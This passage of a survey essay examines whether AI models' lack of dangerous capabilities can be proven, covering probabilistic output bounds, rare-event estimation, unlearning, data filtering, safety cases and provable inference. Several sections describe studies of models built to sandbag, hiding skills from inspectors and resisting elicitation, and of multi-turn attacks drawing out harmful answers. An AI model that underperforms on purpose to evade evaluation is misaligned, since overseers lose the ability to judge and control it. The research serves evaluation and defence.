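More computation settles some open prompts. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, a tolerance 100 times stricter required about 28 times as many runs and settled 77 more prompts, 69 of them as safe. Even then, the average gap between the bounds was 15 percentage points. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability would need a much stricter threshold than 90%, perhaps 99.9999%, and bounds this loose rarely come close to meeting it.

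Longer responses widen the gap. If the most probable token has a probability of 99% at every step, the most probable response has a probability of about 72% at 32 tokens but only 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. The program would then have to settle an enormous number of responses to cover half of the total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues name this growth as a limitation of their method.

If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt has a single response and no prompt is left undecided. With this setting, Qwen3-4B was safe on 215 of the code prompts and risky on 85. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the setting, but people who download the weights can choose their own.

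The bounds also depend on the exact probabilities that the model returns, which vary slightly from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same test, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed. That is too few to affect their conclusions, but each certificate holds only for the probabilities computed in one run. Rounding causes a similar limitation in other verifiers.

### Two other ways to search the responses

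Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but look only for harmful responses. They compare the model's internal values on harmful and harmless examples, and use the difference to decide which branches to extend. Choosing the wrong branches makes the bound weaker but not false, because every harmful response the search finds still has the probability that the model assigns to it.

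The method can find harmful outputs that sampling would almost certainly miss. With a budget of 1,000 tokens per prompt, sampling found nothing harmful and gave only upper bounds on the probability of harm, ranging from 4% to 28%. In most of the same tests, the method proved lower bounds ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. In one experiment, a single improbable token repeatedly led to harmful answers. But a lower bound on harm cannot show that a prompt is safe, and a probability of 10⁻³⁴ is too small to matter in practice.

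*Model checking* explores the possible states of a system to see whether a property holds. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to models with up to 7 billion parameters, each time covering the next 2 to 10 tokens. At each step, the program keeps the most probable tokens until it reaches a set share of the probability or a maximum number of tokens. It groups the rest into one state that it doesn't explore further. A standard model checker then computes, for example, the probability that the text will at some point contain more male terms than female ones. For one prompt and five tokens of Mistral-7B, the result was 3.65%, and the process took about 13 hours and 255,000 states.

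The result is exact for the branches the program keeps but can be far from exact for the model. In that test, each step kept only enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, so five steps could leave only about a third of the total. A reported probability of zero therefore doesn't mean the event is impossible. BEAVER also discards improbable tokens to save memory, but it counts their probability as unsettled, so its bounds remain valid.

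### Zero failures in n trials

Testing at random needs no access to the token probabilities, and it also yields a bound. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, where a failure is any output that shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean record would be surprising. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%:

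(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. If the true rate were that high, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, evaluators would need three billion trials without a failure. If a model answers none of 500 questions about making a toxin, the bound on how often it would answer one is 0.6%, and that bound applies only to questions drawn and asked in the same way.

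Raising the confidence level to 99% changes the rule little, to 4.6/n. It matters more that the trials come from the same distribution as the later uses. If triggers are rare in testing and common in use, as in Srivastava's example, the bound no longer applies to the deployed model.

### Prompts and conversations drawn at random

The same statistics can extend a certificate from single prompts to a population of prompts. The 300 prompts in each of the BEAVER tests were a random sample of the 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of request and instructions that the researchers prepared. BEAVER found that 155 of the 300 code prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B. With 95% confidence, at least 46% of all the code combinations are therefore risky for that model. For email addresses, this lower bound was at least 42% for every model.

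These certificates give only a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky even though some may be. If all 120 open code prompts for Llama-3.3-70B were risky, the share in the sample would be 92% instead of 52%.

An attacker may also spread a request over several turns that each look harmless. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, link questions with similar meanings from a set and generate each conversation as a random walk along the links. In one version, the walk depends on the model's replies. The next question is more likely to be closer to a harmful goal if the model answers, and further away if it refuses. A second model judges whether any reply reveals the harmful information.

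The lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply reached 70% for the worst model tested. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest risk, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest. The method needs only the models' replies, so it works on commercial systems whose weights are secret.

Wang and colleagues bound the probability of a harmful conversation instead of asking whether one exists, because they think a yes-or-no question would not distinguish between models. A hundred questions can form up to ten billion five-turn conversations, and they think a harmful one can be found among that many for any language model. If they are right, the claim that no conversation elicits the harmful information is false for every model, and a better verifier would only confirm that it is false.

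### Events too rare to sample

Since 10,000 trials will almost certainly miss an event that happens once in a hundred million uses, researchers have looked for ways to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this as a distinct problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a particular token highest, given prompts made of tokens drawn independently from simple lists. They ran each model on more than four billion random prompts to find the true probabilities, picked events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

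One approach, *importance sampling*, draws prompts from a distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers the event, and the new distribution makes those prompts 10,000 times as common. About one sample in 100 then triggers the event, and counting each of these as one ten-thousandth gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

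The other approach, activation extrapolation, works from samples instead of looking for prompts that trigger the event. The best version splits the numbers the network computes just before its final step into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then pair the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, so 65,536 samples give more than four billion combinations. This is a small case of the heuristic estimation that ARC, where Wu and Hilton worked, has pursued more broadly.

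Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the event, so it is likely to fail when the trigger is well hidden. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given code, but it is easy to estimate how often the code appears by treating the outputs as random.

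A search that finds no examples of an event estimates its probability as zero, which is the most misleading answer for anyone trying to establish absence. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) address this by approaching the event in stages. For example, their method can reach a one-in-a-million event in six stages if each stage keeps the tenth of the cases closest to the event and generates new cases near those. They work with the network's internal values instead of its prompts, on the same kind of small transformer. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than Wu and Hilton's pairing method on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are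 the worse mistake for a claim of absence, so the less accurate method might be the better choice.

Other researchers have applied these techniques to larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the responses to a given prompt. It alters the model's internal values to make an unsafe version, samples harmful responses from it, and weights them by how probable they are under the original model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used the method of stages on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They studied extremely long responses and, for the open models, endless repetition. They generated prompts by using a separate model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into tokens. The estimates varied substantially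 with the choice of that model, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates for real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They measure the probability that each test query elicits the unwanted behaviour, even if it almost never does, and then track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If p is the highest probability among n queries, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produced no harmful output, developers could use it to forecast that one query in 100,000 would produce such output one time in ten.

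Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances, and forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, the value was the probability that the model would output one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but they were too low 34% of the time and off by a factor of about 50 on average. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000 in the number of queries. Their method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

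### The user chooses the prompt

All of these results assume either a fixed prompt or a fixed distribution of prompts, but a determined user can send any prompt. Suppose one strange prompt always makes a model give dangerous help and has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in the test distribution. It adds only 10⁻²⁰ to the average rate of harm, which is too little for any test to detect. But a user who discovers the prompt can send it every time and post it online for others.

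Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input the model might meet some probability. In principle, a bound on such a distribution could prove that no prompt causes harm, provided the software always picks the most probable token and the proven upper bound on the probability of harm is below the probability of the least likely prompt. Establishing such a bound by sampling is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and all 1,000-token prompts equally likely, each prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the 3/n rule would require more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ trials. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of 10⁻⁹. Their estimates also lack guaranteed error bounds, so they would not be proofs even for probabilities as small as 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of harm would have to exclude anything a model could do by accident, because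 some prompts in so wide a distribution would produce output that meets almost any looser definition.

A certificate for one prompt doesn't carry over to similar prompts. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb replaced "player" in a prompt with near-synonyms, and the probability of male terms was much higher after "athlete" and "champ" than after "contestant" and "jock". In the BEAVER tests with reasoning models, results also depended on the reasoning that came before the answer. For one model, 9 of 10 code prompts were risky after some samples of its reasoning and safe after others.

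The certificates are most useful where the developer controls the prompt. If a program sends a model one of 300 fixed prompts and always takes the most probable token, there are only 300 possible responses, and a judge can check every one. Once users can type their own text, there are too many possible prompts to cover. Users who have the weights can also retrain the model, and a BEAVER certificate doesn't cover the retrained version.

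## Experiments on hidden and removed capabilities

A model can fail a test because it lacks a skill or because evaluators didn't draw the skill out, so researchers have built models for which they know the correct explanation. Some train a model to withhold a skill and then try to recover it. Others try to remove a skill and measure how much effort it takes to bring it back. Recovering the skill refutes any claim that it can't be elicited with that much effort, but if an attempt fails, a better method might still succeed with the same effort.

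### Skills that a model withholds

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters that did well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise performed like a much weaker model. They measured each model's full ability by testing it with the password, then tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning the model without the password.

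For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a choice among four options carries only two bits of information. The answers to 500 questions add up to 125 bytes, which is far too little to teach a model the dozens of school and university subjects in the test, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

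The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as examples, many of which were wrong, they recovered less of the skill, however many they used. This could make it hard to evaluate a model that is better at a task than anyone who could write examples for it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so it needs only someone who can recognise them. It also often recovered most of the skill, but not when the model almost never produced a correct answer.

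*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models with 70 billion parameters each, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the other had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could train them, it classified two correctly.

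Fine-tuning on one correct example fully restored both underperforming models, but only if the example came from the test the model was underperforming on. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from one subject usually recovered the skill in others too, so this transfer seems less reliable when someone has built the model to defeat inspectors. The same training sometimes also raised the scores of honest models, which made the underperforming ones hard to identify. This ambiguity hardly matters for a claim that a capability is absent, because whatever raised the score, the model could do more than the first test suggested.

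Inspectors can also recover a skill without changing the weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal values when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then held a few of those values at the honest level while the model ran. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right setting, and a setting found on school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge about hazardous subjects. But the method requires some case in which the model answers honestly, and it failed on one kind of model that hid the skill more deeply.

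Hidden skills are harder to elicit from newer test models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed to recover a withheld skill, though supervised training on examples quickly restored it. The test model in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) retains its skill, and its concealment partly withstands light training, whether related or unrelated to the skill. Failure to reveal a skill through light fine-tuning is therefore only moderate evidence that the skill is absent. Researchers deliberately built all these models, and it is unclear whether a model that came to hide a skill during ordinary training would be easier or harder to unlock.

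### Agents that stop too early

A model may also do less than it can even when no one has trained it to. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns on each of 41 computer security tasks. Both models stopped on their own in more than 90% of runs, often after concluding they could get no further.

Kang and colleagues then told the models to continue. The table covers the 21 tasks on which they compared methods. The score is the average share of a task's 16 milestones that a model reached in at least one of three runs.

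| How the run continues | MiMo's score | DeepSeek's score | DeepSeek's cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends when the model stops | 32.4% | 25.3% | $0.21 |
| The model gets a request to continue each time it stops | 53.3% | 49.1% | $3.36 |
| The model also restarts from its own notes when it stops often, and records "impossible" as "unproven" | 67.0% | 51.8% | $2.82 |

The idea of writing "unproven" came from reading the notes, in which the models often declared a milestone impossible. DeepSeek later reached the milestone in 10.6% of the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, and MiMo in 13.7%. The models succeeded about twice as often in runs without such a note. A model may be more likely to write one when it is already stuck, so this difference doesn't show that the notes caused the failures.

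With simple requests to continue, progress slowed sharply. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. It scored higher within the same 2,000 turns when the extra restarts were combined with the new way of keeping notes, so a plateau under one way of running an agent is not an upper bound on what the agent can do. Without the extra restarts, the new notes did worse than simple requests to continue. The restarts also lowered the cost by shortening the text that the model had to reread.

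### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or skill. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success strictly. Suppose a model has to unlearn that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 rather than 1949. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights would not be predictably different if the right answer were 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero, so nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights.

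Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not have taught the model those 157, so any it recovered must still have been in its weights.

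The researchers tested three unlearning methods, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For knowledge from the model's original training, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. For invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods, not far above what guessing would give. Experiments that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

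Although failing this test shows that information remains, passing it would not prove that the information was removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. It can't show whether a model has lost the ability to write code, because retraining on some programming problems would teach it to solve others.

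Even smaller retraining budgets can restore suppressed capabilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that a widely used method had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that people can undo unlearning by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and that researchers still poorly understand why this happens. Some newer methods do better. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one unlearned model stayed close to a model that had never seen the data while both were retrained on a tenth of the removed examples, though that is still a small budget.

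### Why matching outputs is not enough

An ideal unlearned model would seem to be one that behaves exactly as if it had never seen the data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small, 100-million-parameter models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

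The two models now behaved almost identically, but the formerly bilingual one relearned Korean much faster in 500 steps of further training. The experiment therefore illustrates the difference between two of the four strengths of claim. A proof that two models give the same outputs on every prompt would not show that they respond the same way to fine-tuning, because that response depends on the weights as well as the function they currently compute.

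Lee and colleagues also distilled the English-only model, meaning they trained a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate its outputs. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, presumably because it had copied that model's behaviour without the weights behind it. In practice there is no English-only model to imitate, but distilling a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning also made relearning much slower.

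Distillation into a new network takes a lot of computation. A variant that takes less partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights with noise, then repairs them by distillation. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed the return of knowledge about biology and hacking, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%.

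### Keeping the knowledge out of training

Developers can also filter the training data, so that there is less to unlearn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

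The researchers tested what the models knew with questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have got 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they also hid the options from the model and scored each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

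They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after all 10,000. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a treatment that disrupts how a trained model processes harmful text.

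This elicitation budget is the largest in any of these experiments but is still modest. The run took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for little extra money. They think the supply of good data may be a greater obstacle, since the data and questions they relied on cost over $200,000 to produce.

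The filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. It would therefore be false to claim that these models lack the capability on all prompts, though the claim might be true for prompts that don't contain the answer. The uplift may be small, though, because a user who has the abstract can read it.

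It is unclear how far these results extend to more capable models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weak for their size, and the tests covered only one subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens, rather than whole documents, becomes more effective as models grow. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text.

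### Certified unlearning

Each of these experiments leaves open whether a stronger attempt at recovery would succeed. *Certified unlearning* aims to answer this with a proof that the unlearned model is practically indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Training involves random choices, so the proof compares two probability distributions over possible models. Let D be the full data set, F the part to remove, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Then U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

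P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without F) ∈ S) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one model than for the other, apart from an extra one in a million.

The set S can be any set of models, including "all models that regain the skill within 10,000 steps of fine-tuning". The guarantee therefore covers every method of recovery, including methods nobody has thought of. Given such a certificate, relearning experiments on the unlearned model would show almost nothing that the same experiments on the retrained model would not.

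In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) proved guarantees of this kind for linear models such as logistic regression. Training these models means minimising a convex, or bowl-shaped, function, which has a single lowest point when a standard extra term is added. Removing a training example moves that point slightly. The developer can estimate the shift from the function's curvature and, in one step, bring the weights close to where retraining would have put them. The method bounds the remaining error and hides it with random noise added during the original training. The errors add up over many removals, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

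The proof doesn't hold for large networks because their training loss doesn't have a single lowest point. Leaving out one document might lead training to a quite different solution, and the curvature around the current weights doesn't limit how far away that solution is. The full table of curvatures for a model with 8 billion parameters would also have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Some later methods don't need the bowl shape and instead add noise during further training, but the noise needed for a strong guarantee tends to make a large model much worse.

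Exact unlearning is possible for any kind of network if the developer plans for it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting the data into parts, training a separate network on each and combining their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the network that was trained on it. But a language model trained on a twentieth of the data would be much weaker than one trained on all of it. A subject such as virology would also appear in every part, so removing it would require retraining every network.

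### What weights can show about training data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that an inspector who receives only the finished weights cannot tell whether a developer used a particular piece of data, because different data can lead to the same weights. For example, a model that only stores the average of its training data ends up with the number 2 whether it trained on 1 and 3 or on 2 and 2.

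Neural networks also learn from averages, since each training step adjusts the weights by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples. If a developer trained a model on a forbidden document, they may be able to find, for each batch that contained it, another batch that didn't but would have changed the weights in almost the same way. The substitute batches make up a plausible history in which the model was never trained on the document yet ended up with nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues constructed such histories for small image classifiers, with a small error at each step.

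If the same weights could result from training with or without a document, they count both as a model that still has to unlearn the document and as one that never learned it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so an auditor has to examine that procedure, for instance by checking a proof of the model's training history.

Weights can still provide strong evidence that a model was trained on something. A model that recites a random 256-bit key without any help was almost certainly trained on it, because the chance of guessing it is 2⁻²⁵⁶. But a model that can't recite the key may have been trained on it without memorising it.

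### "Never trained on it" and "cannot do it"

Even a perfect record of the training data would not be enough to determine what a model can do. For example, a model that has learned to add can produce sums it has never seen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which models combined information from many training documents to infer knowledge that no single document stated. The paper lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can arise this way from data that has passed a filter.

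A model that was never trained on a random key cannot produce it unless the prompt helps, because the key cannot be inferred from other data. The same is roughly true of an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. Most dangerous skills, however, draw on chemistry, biology or programming that developers want a model to know. Proving that a model trained on filtered data lacks such a skill would require showing that the remaining data are not enough to work it out, and there is no known way to do that.

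Certified unlearning has the same limitation. Suppose a model retrained without the listed documents would have the skill with probability q. The definition guarantees that the unlearned model has it with probability at most e^ε·q + δ. If q is 1%, ε is 0.1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 1.1%. But if the model can learn the skill from textbooks that stayed in the training data, q may be close to 1, and the bound would not rule out the unlearned model having the skill.

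## What developers and evaluators use in place of a proof

Developers have no proof that a model lacks dangerous skills when they decide whether to release it, but they can offer an argument from test results. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power present such arguments in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments open to AI developers into four groups. The first, that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, is the only one that claims a capability is absent. The others are that outside controls would stop the model from causing one, that people can trust it not to, and that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

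### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It splits the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test:

1. The developer lists ways the model could lead to serious harm, such as helping an unskilled person break into a company's network.
2. For each of these, the developer chooses *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and which the model should manage if it could do the harm.
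3. The developer fixes the test conditions, including the tools and the number of attempts.
4. If the model fails the proxy tasks under these conditions, the developer concludes that it can't do the harm.

Suppose the proxy task is to take over a practice network of ten machines with outdated software. A model that could break into a well-defended company should be able to take over this network too. If the model being tested fails, evaluators conclude that it can't break into the company. The inference is valid, so any mistake must be in one of the two premises.

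Nobody has a reliable formula for converting a model's scores on practice networks into success rates against real companies, so security experts have to estimate how the two are related. A model that can't take over a practice network alone may still give a person enough help to break into a company.

The argument also requires that the model would fail under every elicitation method a real attacker might try, not just in one test. This is another claim of absence, though about an easier task. Developers support it by trying to elicit the model's best performance. They remove its training to refuse, fine-tune it on similar tasks, improve the surrounding program and allow many attempts. The experiments on hidden skills show that such efforts can still miss a great deal.

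Developers add a safety margin to allow for these mistakes. They may choose a proxy much easier than the harmful task, or act while the score is still well below the level they fear. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, designed its tests to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective training computation to become dangerous. Whether that margin is enough is a judgement. A written safety case at least sets out these judgements separately, so a reviewer can dispute them one at a time.

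### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that its designers hardened, without deliberately planting a way in. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. Both Astra models compromised it unaided in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Less than eight months earlier, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended practice network.

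The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, as a test of inability should, because safeguards hide what a model can do.

The new result doesn't refute the finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model's weights haven't changed, but it does mean that a safety case for one model is little help in assessing the next. Once models pass a proxy task, evaluators can no longer rely on it and need a harder one. A model that just fails a harder proxy may also be closer to being capable of real damage.

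Evidence about an old model can also go out of date, because people find better ways to use the model. Kang and others doubled the score of the model MiMo by changing how its runs continued, without changing its weights. A proof that covered every elicitation within a stated budget would not go out of date in this way.

### What developers' frameworks ask for

The leading developers publish frameworks that list which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a convincing case that a model was not close to a dangerous threshold. Testers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and they had to test versions without the safety training that could mask a skill. They also needed enough resources for their results to indicate what realistic attackers could do. Google DeepMind's Frontier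 Safety Framework uses "early warning" tests, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level of capability.

None of these documents requires a formal proof. Instead, they set out whether developers should assume a capability is present when tests are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it applied stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. This seems the right default when a test can't show that a capability is absent, but it also means that as models improve, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI rates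 both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute's results support that rating, so any safety case for those models has to rest on safeguards and controls.

### Proofs of which model answered

An outside evaluator often reaches a model only over the internet and has to trust that the model it tests is the one the public gets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to remove the need for that trust. The developer commits to a model and then proves, for each response, that this model produced it.

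The prototype, FlashProve, uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the model's weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. For each request, a GPU then produces a proof that the committed weights generated the tokens. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

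Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) gives the costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, or 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally |
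| Storing a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but only when it proves 24 requests together.

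At these speeds, a developer could attach proofs to a whole evaluation. For the 500-question test about making a toxin, with each question and answer filling 1,024 tokens, one GPU could generate proofs for all the answers in under 80 minutes. Checking them on a single processor thread would take about three hours. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging such proofs into an attestation that a model with a given fingerprint obtained a given score. The questions would have to be fixed beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could run thousands and publish only the ones the model failed.

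This kind of attestation would rule out a swapped model or an invented score. It would not fix the evaluation's main weakness, because a model that underperforms on purpose would still receive a valid attestation.

FlashProve is more useful for claims that a capability is present. If an evaluator finds a prompt that elicits dangerous help from a model with secret weights, a proof of inference lets everyone else confirm that those weights produced the answer. If anyone ever proved that a model lacked a capability, the certificate would include the fingerprint, and users could check that the certified weights, not a fine-tuned copy, had answered them.

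For now, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for an agent working on a computer network for hundreds of turns. According to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy it.

The software may also contain mistakes. The team proved in Lean that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how mistakes in such software can be exploited. Google had published a proof that it knew a very efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common kind of encryption. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits exploited errors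 in Google's code to produce a proof of an even better result, even though it had no new circuit. Google has since fixed the errors, and its scientific claims still stand.

Other ways to establish which model is running take less computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic between chips and rerunning a random sample of it in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later substitute. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes confidential computing, in which a chip attests which software it is running. This requires trusting the chip's maker, whereas a zkSNARK relies on mathematics and a checker that anyone can inspect.

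### Proofs of what a model was trained on

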